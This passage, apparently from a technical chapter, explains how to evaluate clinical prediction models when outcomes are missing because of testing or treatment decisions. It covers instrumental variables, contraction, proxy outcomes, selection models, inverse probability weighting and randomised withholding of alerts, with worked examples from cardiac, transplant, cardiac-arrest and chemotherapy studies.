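P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Cov(SY, Z | X = x) / Cov(S, Z | X = x),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The formula is correct only under a further condition: the amount by which the choice of team changes a patient's chance of a test must be uncorrelated with her unrecorded risk of disease.

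Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which this holds. In the first, the record contains everything that helps predict the disease. In the second, the unrecorded facts that influence testing are independent of those that influence the disease. Ignorability already holds in both, so an evaluator could use ordinary weighting without an instrument. The third allows unrecorded signs to influence both testing and disease, provided a given sign adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of a test with every team. For example, if looking grey adds 20 points with one team, it must add 20 with all of them.

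This condition is hard to believe for teams with very different testing rates. Team C already tests 95% of its patients, so it cannot add 20 percentage points for anybody. For teams A and C, the formula gives (2.375 − 0.5)/85, or 2.2%, which is impossible because team C has already found the disease in 2.4% of its patients. The records can therefore refute the condition, but an answer inside the range, such as the 2.6% from teams A and B, does not confirm it.

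Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Models trained using the range were more accurate than models trained using the single value, even when the simulated officers satisfied the condition. They think this is probably because the formula divides by a covariance that is hard to estimate. When teams differ little in how much they test, this covariance is close to zero, and small errors in estimating it become large errors in the answer.

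The evaluator can also reach a single value by plotting the share of patients each team found to be ill against its testing rate and extending the line to 100%. Rambachan and colleagues mention earlier work that extrapolates across decision makers in a similar way. A line through A and B gives a disease probability of 2.8%, and one through B and C gives 2.5%. The second is easier to trust because it extends the line by only 5 percentage points of testing, compared with 40 for the first.

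### Contraction

Courts have the same problem as hospitals, since nobody can know whether a defendant would have returned for trial unless a judge released him. For this setting, *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human decision makers even when the humans use unrecorded information. It works as follows:

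1. Find the judge who released the largest share of randomly assigned defendants, say 90 of 100.
2. To evaluate an algorithm that would release 70, remove from those 90 the 20 with the highest predicted risk.
3. Count how many of the remaining 70 failed to return, and divide by 100.
4. Compare the result with the failure rate of a stricter judge who released 70 of her 100 defendants.

Every outcome in this calculation is real, and random assignment makes the two judges' defendants comparable.

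A hospital could do something similar with tests. Team B tested 600 of 1,000 patients and found 18 cases. An evaluator keeps the 100 tested patients with the highest model scores. If 9 of the 18 cases are among them, then using the model to select from team B's list finds 9 cases with 100 tests, compared with the 5 that team A found with the same number.

This result applies only to a model that chooses from team B's list. Without that restriction, the model might have picked some of the 400 patients whom team B did not test, and nobody knows whether they were ill. Similarly, an unrestricted algorithm might have released some of the ten defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained. Rambachan and colleagues therefore describe contraction as reporting one point from the range of failure rates that the data allow. Contraction also cannot evaluate a plan to test more patients than the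 highest-testing team did, or give the model's sensitivity, which depends on the total number of cases.

Variation between clinicians doesn't help with patients whom none of them test. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) proposes filling in labels where experts consistently agree. Chen and colleagues summarise the rule as treating a case as negative if decision makers consistently reject it. This is reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise. But if every doctor in a department dismisses chest pain in young women, the rule labels those women healthy, and a model that also predicts low risk for them will look accurate.

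### Rosters are rarely random

Few hospitals assign patients to doctors at random. The night team sees different patients from the day team, and a senior doctor may take the sickest patients. An evaluator can check whether patients' recorded characteristics are similar across teams, and can limit comparisons to patients who arrived at the same hour and day of the week, but unrecorded differences may remain.

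Whether the exclusion condition holds depends on the label. If the label is whether the patient arrived with a blocked artery, the team cannot change it. If the label is whether the patient received a stent, a cardiologist who places stents more readily will produce more positives from patients with the same arteries. If the label is death within 30 days, all the other care the team gives can affect it.

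### Later outcomes that stand in for the label

An untested patient with a blocked artery may collapse a week later. A hospital that follows every patient can use such events as a substitute for the missing label. Schubert and colleagues did this in the ECG study described earlier, and lenders do the same when they check whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card.

The substitute, Ỹ, is 1 for patients who have the event. Rambachan and colleagues formalise its use with the assumption that it is equally informative in both groups, meaning that it agrees with the true disease status equally often among tested and untested patients with the same covariates:

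P(Ỹ = Y | S = 0, X = x) = P(Ỹ = Y | S = 1, X = x).

Suppose 12% of tested patients have the disease, and a cardiac event follows within 30 days in 25% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it. Then 9.9% of tested patients have either the disease or an event, but not both. Suppose this percentage is the same among untested patients, 1.7% of whom have an event. If all of those events occur in patients without the disease, 8.2% of the untested (9.9% − 1.7%) have the disease. If all of them occur in patients with the disease, 11.6% (9.9% + 1.7%) have it. The probability of disease among the untested is therefore between 8.2% and 11.6%, a usefully narrow range.

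The assumption of equal agreement may also be wrong. Suppose only 3% of the untested have the disease, and it leads to events as often as it does among the tested. The event rate is still 1.7%, but event and disease now disagree in only 3.2% of patients. Most disagreements are diseased patients who had no event, so they become rarer as the disease does. When the event is this uncommon, assuming equal agreement is close to assuming that the disease is equally common among the tested and untested, which is the ignorability assumption again.

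An evaluator could instead assume that the event rates of 25% with the disease and 1% without it also apply to untested patients. The disease probability is then (1.72 − 1)/(25 − 1), or 3%, which is correct in this example. But doctors treat the disease when a test reveals it, and treatment prevents events, so the event rate may be higher in untested patients with the disease. If it were 50%, then 2.47% of all untested patients would have an event, and the same calculation would give a disease probability of 6.1%, about twice the true figure.

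Follow-up has other problems. A hospital may never learn of an event if the patient goes elsewhere for care. Patients who stay in hospital for a test have more blood tests, which reveal heart damage that would otherwise go unnoticed. Some events may also be unrelated to the disease, as in the ECG study. If no recorded outcome is suitable, evaluators can ask experts to estimate the missing one, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* does for patients after cardiac arrest.

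### Untested patients with signs of a missed heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer combined follow-up with variation between shifts. They studied 246,265 emergency visits at a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015, excluding patients who were 80 or older or who had a poor prognosis. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation after 2.9% of the visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if a stent or bypass operation followed, as it did for 14.6% of tests.

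Their model used 16,405 variables known when the patient arrived. Among tested patients held out from training, the share of positive tests rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Many patients with high predicted risk were not tested, and the predictions implied 2,738 positives among them in the held-out data, compared with 266 among those tested, which the researchers considered implausible. The model did not include ECG tracings, which doctors had seen. When the researchers added the tracings for patients who had an ECG, predicted risk fell for every one of the untested patients with the highest predictions.

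The researchers counted adverse cardiac events among untested patients over the next 30 days instead of filling in the missing labels, using the same three kinds of event as the ECG study. Such events followed 1.1% of untested visits overall. When they sorted these visits into the risk groups defined among tested patients, the rate was 6.8% in the second-highest tenth and 15.6% in the highest. Under common clinical rules, a risk above 2% is reason to consider a test. They could count events other than deaths only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates may be higher.

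Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among those in the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 4.3% had an adverse event. Doctors seem not to have suspected heart trouble in these patients.

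Untested patients with higher scores had more adverse events, so the model ranked patients usefully outside the tested group, although its probabilities were far too high. However, the researchers had given it predictions of adverse events learned from other untested patients, so it was partly built to rank those events. A model trained only on test results might have done worse.

Comparing shifts gave a more direct check on whether more testing would help. The team on duty depends on when a patient arrives, and some teams test more than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients across shifts, adjusting for the year, week, weekday, hour and predicted risk. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly between high-testing and low-testing shifts, and predicted risk differed very slightly. On average, patients on high-testing shifts were no healthier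 afterwards. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of roughly a third.

This is good evidence that some high-risk patients needed a test, but it assumes that shifts affected survival only through heart testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that better care in general should also have helped low-risk patients, who did not benefit. That argument is not conclusive, because there are few deaths to prevent among low-risk patients. The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. By their widest estimate, 5.8% of the highest-risk patients were tested in the quarter of shifts that tested least, and 32.3% in the quarter that tested most. If testing explained the whole difference in mortality, every eleven extra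 tests would have prevented about one death.

They estimate that the number of untested patients who should have had a test is between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number tested. The lower figure counts only the group with a clear reduction in mortality, and the higher one assumes that tests would be as worthwhile in untested patients as in tested ones with the same predicted risk. Neither figure gives the model's sensitivity. Even on the shifts with the highest testing rates, about 68% of the highest-risk patients were not tested, so applying the calculation used for teams A and B to those shifts alone would leave a range 68 points wide.

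### Equations in which testing depends on the disease

Liu and Zhou proposed a different solution in 2010, which To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari (2016), in *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface*, extend from two disease categories to three. It consists of two logistic regressions, in which the logarithm of the odds is a straight-line function of the variables. Leaving out covariates other than the score h, they are

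log odds of disease = a₀ + a₁h

log odds of a test = b₀ + b₁h + λY.

The unusual term, λY, allows diseased and healthy patients with the same records to have different chances of being tested. If λ is zero, ignorability holds. exp(λ) is the odds of disease among tested patients divided by the odds among untested patients with the same records, which is the reciprocal of the ratio that Γ limits. The sensitivity analysis lets this ratio vary between patients within a chosen limit, whereas this model assumes it is the same for everyone and estimates it from the data.

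It seems odd that the data could supply the estimate, when every possible μ0(x) produces the same records. The information comes from the straight lines. Hu, Yu and Li (2024), in *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status*, use a version in which the disease equation describes only tested patients, and their derivation makes the source clear. Let r = exp(−λ), the odds of disease among the untested relative to the tested. For patients with score h, the odds of having no test are

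exp(−b₀ − b₁h) × [1 − μ1(h) + r μ1(h)].

If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the log odds of a test are linear in the score. Any other value of r makes the relationship curved. The records show both the testing rate and μ1(h), so the method can estimate r from the curvature.

Both papers prove that such models are identified under certain conditions. To Duc and colleagues argue that two sets of parameters could produce the same records only if a difference between certain curves were a straight line, which cannot happen if the test result is related to the disease. Hu and colleagues also require the marker under study to be continuous.

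### Reading a large difference from a slight bend

Even if the equations are exactly right, the bend can be very slight. Suppose a score has three equally spaced values, with 1,000 patients at each. The table shows two values of r that fit the same records perfectly.

| Score | Tested | Diseased among the tested | Diseased among the untested if r = 1/4 | Diseased among the untested if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
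| Low | 10% | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| Middle | 25% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| High | 56.5% | 90% | 69% | 97% |

If the model flags the high group, its sensitivity is 72% in the first case and 48% in the second. In principle, more score values would distinguish the two cases. Halfway between the middle and high groups, r = 1/4 implies that clinicians tested 40.4% of patients, and r = 4 implies 38.1%. Ignorability would require a straight line. Drawn between the same low and high groups, that line would put the middle group's testing rate at 27.5% instead of 25%. Clinicians could easily produce differences of this size without using any unrecorded information, for example by testing more readily once a score passes a familiar cut-off.

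To, Adimari and Chiogna (2019), in *Improving estimation of the volume under the ROC surface*, list this among several weaknesses of the approach. The proof of identification covers only the chosen equations, the data cannot show whether those equations are appropriate, and estimates of the parameters corresponding to λ are typically highly biased even in fairly large samples.

Their remedy is a variable that they also call an instrument, although it does the opposite job to a duty roster. It must be related to the disease but have no influence on testing once disease status and the other covariates are taken into account. A genetic variant that no doctor knew about might qualify. Suppose 12% of carriers test positive, 8% test negative and the rest have no test, while for non-carriers the figures are 3% and 9.5%. Let p be the chance of a test for a diseased patient and q the chance for a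 healthy one, the same in both groups. The diseased and the healthy must add up to everyone:

0.12/p + 0.08/q = 1

0.03/p + 0.095/q = 1.

The only solution is p = 60% and q = 10%, so 20% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers have the disease. This solution doesn't require assuming a straight-line relationship. But it is wrong if doctors asked about family history, because carriers would then be more likely to be tested for a reason other than the disease.

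### A good fit among the tested

Hu and colleagues used their method to measure how well the Mini Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, detects Alzheimer's disease. The reference standard was a brain autopsy, which was missing for 89.8% of the 15,564 patients aged 65 to 70. Patients with an autopsy had died and were probably less healthy than the others, so ignorability was doubtful.

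The estimated AUROC was 0.614 among patients with an autopsy, 0.584 assuming ignorability, and 0.791 with the new method. According to the fitted equations, the odds of an autopsy were about 22 times as high for patients with Alzheimer's disease as for similar patients without it. An earlier method that allows for the same kind of selection gave 0.744, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.289 to 2.778, which extends well outside the possible AUROC range of 0 to 1. The new method's interval was 0.779 to 0.803.

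That interval allows for chance but not for equations of the wrong form. In one of the researchers' simulations, both equations lacked a necessary squared term. The AUROC was still almost unbiased, but the 95% intervals for sensitivity at a specificity of 90% contained the true value only 90% of the time with 5,000 patients. With 10,000 patients, this fell to 84% because the intervals were narrower but no closer to the true value.

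Hu and colleagues tested the fit of both equations to the Alzheimer's data and found no significant problem. The first test compares the disease equation with results among patients who had an autopsy, so it cannot detect an error in what the equations imply about patients who did not. The testing equation includes disease status, which is missing for patients without an autopsy, so the second test checks whether the two equations together reproduce the autopsy rate among patients with given records.

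The highly significant estimate of λ confirms that ignorability fails, as the researchers claim, only if the log odds of an autopsy are a straight line apart from λ. An analyst who set λ to zero and let the autopsy rate follow the curve that the researchers fitted would fit the records equally well and get an AUROC of about 0.58.

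## When treatment, not testing, hides the outcome

Unlike an untested patient, a treated patient usually has a label, but it may not be for the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying within five years without heart surgery, to help doctors decide whether to operate. If a surgeon operates and the patient is alive five years later, the EMR correctly records the survival. That record doesn't show whether the model was right, because nobody knows whether the patient would have survived without the operation.

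Using treated patients' outcomes without accounting for treatment makes a good model look bad. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for half of a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 patients and a 40% risk for the other half, and both figures are exactly right for untreated patients. Doctors treat 100 of the low-risk patients and 400 of the high-risk ones, and treatment halves the risk of death.

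| Outcomes used | Deaths, low risk | Deaths, high risk | Observed / predicted deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes if nobody had treatment | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| All recorded outcomes | 45 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Untreated patients only | 40 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Untreated patients, weighted | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

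An evaluator who uses every recorded outcome finds 165 deaths where the model predicted 250, and wrongly concludes that the model overestimates risk. Dropping the treated patients corrects the calibration, because these doctors chose whom to treat by predicted risk alone, but it leaves high-risk patients underrepresented, which makes the AUROC incorrect. Weighting each untreated patient by one divided by the chance of going untreated (80% for low-risk patients, 20% for high-risk patients) corrects both.

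### Performance under a stated policy

The evaluator has to say which treatment policy the predictions assume. Let Yᵃ be the outcome a patient would have under policy a, such as "no surgery for five years". The target is the model's performance if everyone had followed that policy, for example the average squared error, E[(Yᵃ − h(X))²]. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) also covers policies that treat a chosen share of patients, such as 20% or 50%.

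The right target is often performance under usual care. A manager who wants to know how many patients will need an intensive care bed next week means patients treated as usual. The recorded outcomes reflect that care, so treatment creates no problem. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. If the treatments in the records are also part of usual care where the hospital will use the model, the evaluator has no reason to remove their effect. This holds only if usual care stays roughly the same, and it may change if the model's own alerts prompt treatment.

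For a model of untreated risk, Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against shifting all the predictions until their average matches the recorded outcomes, and against adding treatment to the model as an extra predictor. Both methods change the model under evaluation, so they can hide its faults. Shifting the predictions would also hide the fact that the new patients have more chronic illness than the model allows for, if they do.

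### Weighting for a single treatment decision

When doctors decide on treatment only once, the weighting works as it does for tests, with "followed the policy" in place of "had the test". Let F be 1 for patients who followed the policy and 0 for the rest. Boyer and colleagues prove that

E[(Yᵃ − h(X))²] = E[F × (Y − h(X))² / P(F = 1 | X)]

if ignorability and positivity hold for following the policy. Ignorability now means that similar patients who did and did not follow the policy would have had the same risk under it. The proof also needs consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome of a patient who followed the policy is the outcome she would have under it. This fails if "treatment" covers several versions with different effects.

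Boyer and colleagues keep the variables the model uses separate from those needed to control confounding. As with testing, the weights can therefore depend on every variable in X, and the model does not have to be correct. They also extend the result to AUROC and calibration.

Ignoring treatment can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model. In one simulation, about half the patients received a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome. One prediction model ignored treatment, and the other was fitted to predict what the outcome would be without treatment. The first model had a lower average squared error on the recorded outcomes, 2.9 against 5.5. For outcomes without treatment, the first model's true error was 3.6 and the second's was 1.0. Weighting recovered both true errors.

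Boyer and colleagues also evaluated a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins, using 4,149 participants in an American cohort study, half of them as the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.708 on the recorded outcomes. For outcomes without statins, the estimates were 0.778 by weighting, 0.727 by predicting the missing outcomes and 0.751 by the doubly robust method. Boyer and colleagues take the differences between these three estimates as a sign that at least one of the two supporting models, for statin use or for the outcome, was wrong.

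### Leaving a confounder out of the weights

Unrecorded reasons for treatment tend to bias the estimate in the opposite direction from unrecorded reasons for testing. When doctors choose the patients they worry about, testing gives the evaluator labels from the sicker patients, while treatment leaves her with untreated outcomes from the healthier ones.

Suppose half of the 500 high-risk patients in the example look grey, but nobody records this. Without treatment, 60% of the grey patients and 20% of the others would die. Doctors treat 225 of the grey patients and 175 of the others. Of the 100 left untreated, 30 are expected to die instead of 40. Weighting turns those 30 deaths into 150, but the true number without treatment is 200. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths falls to 0.80, although the model's average prediction is still exactly right.

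Pajouheshnia and colleagues found the same bias in simulations. They developed a model on 1,000 untreated patients and tested it on 1,000 others, half of whom received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 15 scenarios. The table shows the average ratio of observed to predicted outcomes for five of these scenarios. The true ratio was 1.00 in each.

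| How doctors chose whom to treat | Ignoring treatment | Dropping the treated | Weighting the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By recorded risk | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| By risk that includes a weak hidden predictor | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| By risk that includes a moderate hidden predictor | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| By risk that includes a strong hidden predictor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

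The "weak" hidden predictor affected the outcome as much as each of the model's two predictors, and the strong one had four times that effect on the log odds. With the strong predictor, the weighted evaluation suggested that the model predicted more than twice as many outcomes as it should, a much larger error than the one from ignoring treatment. Few clinical signs are likely to be that strong, but even the weak predictor produced an error of 13%.

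Weighting also failed when there was no hidden predictor but doctors treated nearly everyone with a risk above 18%. The weighted AUROC averaged 0.57, compared with a true value of 0.67, because hardly any high-risk patients were left untreated to represent those who were treated. Ignoring treatment gave 0.59. Treatment guidelines often recommend such a cut-off, so hospitals that follow them closely can be the hardest places to evaluate a model that predicts risk without treatment.

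### Policies that last for months or years

Patients can start or stop a drug at any time, so following a policy may involve many decisions. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, adapt weighting to this setting:

1. Start with all patients at the time of prediction.
2. Follow each patient for as long as her treatment matches the policy, and censor her when it departs, meaning that her later outcomes no longer count. Under a policy of no treatment, a patient who starts the drug in the third year contributes two years.
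3. Weight the patients who remain by one divided by the probability of having followed the policy so far.

Let Fₖ be 1 if a patient follows the policy at visit k, and let Hₖ be her recorded history up to that visit, for a patient who has followed the policy until then and has not had the outcome. The weight after visit k is

1 / [P(F₀ = 1 | H₀) × P(F₁ = 1 | H₁) × … × P(Fₖ = 1 | Hₖ)].

If a patient's chances of staying untreated at three visits were 90%, 80% and 50%, she counts as 1/(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 2.8 patients, after the third. If she had died between the second and third visits, her death would count as 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.4 deaths.

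Ignorability now has to hold at every visit. If Tᵃ is the time at which the patient would have the outcome under the policy, the condition is

P(Fₖ = 1 | Hₖ, Tᵃ) = P(Fₖ = 1 | Hₖ).

Among patients with the same history who have followed the policy so far, those who depart from it now must have the same risk of the outcome as those who continue, if both groups were to keep following it. Positivity must also hold at every visit.

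The patient history used to calculate the weights has to include measurements made after the prediction. For example, a doctor may start a drug in the second year because a blood test has worsened. The evaluator needs that result, even though it was not available when the model made its prediction.

A simpler method is to drop everyone who ever departed from the policy. This biases the results even if doctors choose treatments at random, because a patient who dies in the first month has no chance to start treatment later. Patients who die early therefore stay in the analysis, while many who live longer are removed. Keogh and van Geloven compared the methods in 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients with five visits. The table gives their results for a policy of no treatment.

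| | True value | Dropping anyone treated | Censoring and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, observed / predicted outcomes | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Accurate model, AUROC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| Model that overestimates risk, observed / predicted outcomes | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |

Dropping treated patients made the accurate model seem to underestimate risk and hid most of the other model's error.

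They then left out of the weights a variable that influenced both treatment and outcome. In the simulation with stronger effects, this lowered the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes by 0.149 under the policy of no treatment. Including only the variable's value at the first visit still lowered the ratio by 0.108, because doctors had responded to later values. Under a policy of immediate, continuous treatment, the first value was enough because simulated patients who started treatment never stopped, so the decision at the first visit determined who followed that policy. The AUROC changed by at most 0.036 in these four cases, so an evaluator who checked only the AUROC could miss most of the error.

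Keogh and van Geloven also tested violations of positivity and wrongly specified weights. Across all the failures they tested, censoring and weighting was less biased than dropping treated patients in 110 of 128 comparisons. Pajouheshnia and colleagues did not find that advantage for calibration when a predictor was hidden. But patients in their simulations had only one treatment decision, at the start, so dropping treated patients did not also over-represent early deaths.

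Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health, with a transplant now and with no transplant at all. The mean predicted risk was 11.7% with a transplant and 54.1% without one. The weighted AUROC was only 0.552 with a transplant, compared with 0.781 without one. Ignorability is more plausible here than in most hospital data because the weights included blood group, region and repeated measurements of disease severity, which strongly influence who receives a liver. But a surgeon can still turn down an organ because the patient looks too frail.

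### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Weighting is harder to defend when doctors choose treatment by predicting the same outcome that the evaluator wants to know. For example, many patients are still in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record shows the death but not whether the patient would have woken with continued treatment.

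*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 such patients at one American centre from 2010 to 2022. The researchers treated the outcome as known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. They classed the remaining 1,429 as indeterminate. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest that prevented doctors from seeing whether the brain would recover.

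Whether all 562 belong in the indeterminate group depends on the target. If the target is the outcome under continued treatment, we arguably know the outcome of a patient who died of organ failure despite full treatment. Her outcome is unknown only if the target is whether her brain would have recovered had her other organs not failed.

Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each indeterminate case. They estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. The researchers converted each answer to a number, usually the top of its range, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

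They then evaluated the models separately on the two groups. For known outcomes they used the AUROC and the average squared error. For indeterminate cases they used the average absolute difference between the model's prediction and the experts' mean estimate. The table compares three versions of one neural network.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Difference from experts, indeterminate cases |
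|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three versions have about the same AUROC, but the first version's predictions for indeterminate patients differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. Anyone who evaluated the versions only on patients with known outcomes would favour the first and miss this disagreement.

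However, the third version is not a better model. Its predictions agreed with the experts largely because it gave nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. For patients with known outcomes, its squared error was much higher than 0.22, the error from predicting that group's average recovery rate of 68% for every patient.

### Expert estimates as evidence of belief

A model that agrees with the experts is accurate only if the experts are accurate. Their estimates may be too pessimistic, because doctors usually withdraw life support from similar patients, so even an experienced specialist has rarely seen what happens when treatment continues. If all the experts are too pessimistic, a model that matches their estimates will score well, and the outcomes in the data cannot reveal the error.

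The experts also often disagreed. In 686 of the 1,429 cases, at least one put the chance of recovery at 1% or less and at least one put it above 1%, a threshold the researchers consider clinically important. Even when the average estimate was 3%, therefore, the experts may have disagreed about whether the patient had any realistic chance. The choice of numbers for the seven categories mattered less, since other reasonable choices changed the differences from the experts' estimates by a few percentage points at most.

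Comparisons with other models show how strongly this measure of agreement favours low predictions. The researchers trained two versions of each of three standard types of model, one on the experts' average estimates and the other with every indeterminate patient labelled as having no chance of recovery. For all three types, the second version's predictions for new patients were closer to the experts' estimates. For one type, the average difference was 0.140, compared with 0.164 for the version trained on the experts' estimates.

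Evaluators can still use expert estimates to set the limits in a sensitivity analysis, like the doctors' range of 1% to 5% in the earlier example, and to identify patients for whom a model's prediction needs an explanation. They could also ask the same experts to assess patients whose outcomes are known, without revealing those outcomes. If only 5% of the patients given a 5% chance of recovery did recover, the experts' other estimates would deserve more trust. Even then, the evaluators would have to assume that the experts judge patients with known and unknown outcomes equally well.

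### A chemotherapy model evaluated without randomisation

Some evaluations of treatment predictions now state their causal assumptions. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2026) presents CTX, a model for a common type of early breast cancer. CTX uses clinical data and microscope images of the tumour to predict the five-year risk of recurrence with hormone therapy alone and with chemotherapy added. The difference between the two risks is the predicted benefit of chemotherapy.

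The researchers evaluated CTX on 1,994 patients from five cohorts, and 40.7% of these patients had chemotherapy. Treatment was not randomized, so the researchers used inverse probability weighting. Among patients with a predicted benefit of at least two percentage points, those who had chemotherapy had a recurrence rate 0.42 times that of those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88). Among the other patients, the ratio was 1.40 (0.77 to 2.57).

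The researchers could check some of the assumptions behind these figures against the data. Weighting reduced the average standardised difference in recorded covariates between the treatment groups from 0.376 to 0.125, below their 0.20 threshold for a negligible difference. The largest difference fell from 1.036 to 0.281, so at least one covariate remained clearly unbalanced. They could also partly check positivity using the estimated probabilities of treatment, and they capped the weights at 10.

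Consistency is doubtful because CTX counts all chemotherapy as a single treatment, regardless of the drugs, doses and schedule. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this. Records of the regimens could show how much they varied.

The researchers cannot check ignorability from the data, and they state that confounding from unmeasured factors "cannot be excluded". One possible confounder is a genomic recurrence score, which guidelines recommend for deciding on chemotherapy but which was available for only 983 of the patients. For the others, an oncologist may have seen a high score and prescribed chemotherapy because of it, and the weights could not adjust for the score directly. This would make chemotherapy look less effective than it is. The ratio of 1.40 in the low-benefit group is consistent with such confounding, since chemotherapy is unlikely to cause recurrences, but it could also be due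 to chance.

Biswas and colleagues compared the model's predicted risk for each patient under the treatment she received with her actual outcome, and found a calibration slope of 1.00, the ideal value. But the predicted benefit also depends on her predicted risk under the treatment she did not receive, which this comparison cannot test.

A companion study evaluates CTX in TAILORx, a trial that randomly assigned patients with intermediate genomic scores to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. Random assignment ensures ignorability by design for those patients, but not for patients with high scores, for whom the chemotherapy decision may matter most.

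## Randomised alerts and sampled tests

A hospital can randomise tests as well as treatments. If it selects patients for testing at random, with probabilities it has set, then tested and untested patients differ only by chance, even in characteristics the record leaves out. The evaluator can then use those probabilities to weight the tested patients without assuming ignorability.

The derivation of inverse probability weighting needed that assumption because clinicians may test two patients with the same X at different rates, for reasons in U. Suppose instead that a computer gives each patient a chance of a test, p(h), that depends only on the model's score. Then

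P(S = 1 | X, Y, U) = p(h(X)),

and for any measure m,

E[S m / p(h(X))] = E[p(h(X)) m / p(h(X))] = E[m].

The hospital chose p(h), so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it with a model that could be wrong. Positivity holds as long as p(h) is never zero. Randomly assigning patients to the testing teams in the earlier example achieves less, because each team still decides whom to test partly from unrecorded signs.

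### Alerts against predictable tests

Corbin and colleagues applied this idea to their Stanford models of abnormal haematocrit, troponin I and sodium results. The models would trigger an alert against any order with a highly predictable result. If clinicians comply, those tests are not done. The evaluation then includes only the results that are harder to predict, so a model that works as intended seems to be getting worse.

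Suppose clinicians order 1,000 tests. The model predicts a 5% chance of an abnormal result for 400 of them, 50% for 200 and 95% for 400, and these probabilities are correct. An alert appears for predictions below 10% or above 90%, and clinicians always respond by cancelling the test. The hospital can withhold a random tenth of the alerts so that those tests go ahead.

| Results used | Abnormal, predicted 5% | Abnormal, predicted 50% | Abnormal, predicted 95% | AUROC |
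|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 orders | 20 of 400 | 100 of 200 | 380 of 400 | 0.93 |
| Every alert shown | none tested | 100 of 200 | none tested | 0.50 |
| A tenth of alerts withheld, no weights | 2 of 40 | 100 of 200 | 38 of 40 | 0.72 |
| A tenth of alerts withheld, weighted | 20 of 400 | 100 of 200 | 380 of 400 | 0.93 |

Each result from a withheld alert has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Orders that never qualified for an alert have a weight of 1.

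Corbin and colleagues simulated such a deployment on the 10,000 orders from 2020 that they had kept for each test. They deleted the result of every order that would have triggered an alert, unless they had randomly withheld the alert, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, they withheld 5% of alerts and lowered the alert threshold from 99% certainty to 51%. The unweighted AUROC fell at first, because easy cases were disappearing. It then rose back towards the true value, because at a low threshold almost every order qualifies for an alert and most of the remaining results come from the random 5%. At worst, the unweighted AUROC was about 20% too low, an error that the researchers note could lead a hospital to scrap a successful model. The weighted AUROC matched the true one at every threshold.

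They then fixed the threshold at 90% and varied the share of withheld alerts from 99% to 1%. The weighted estimates remained correct on average but varied more as fewer alerts were withheld. In the example of 1,000 orders, withholding 10% of alerts leaves 280 results, which give about as much precision as 122 equally weighted results. Withholding 1% leaves 208 results, equivalent to about 12.

A hospital can work out in advance how many alerts to withhold. To estimate a 5% rate of abnormal results to within two percentage points, it needs to withhold about 460. Reaching that number takes about 9,100 qualifying orders if the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, and about 46,000 if it withholds 1%.

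### Why overridden alerts count as missing

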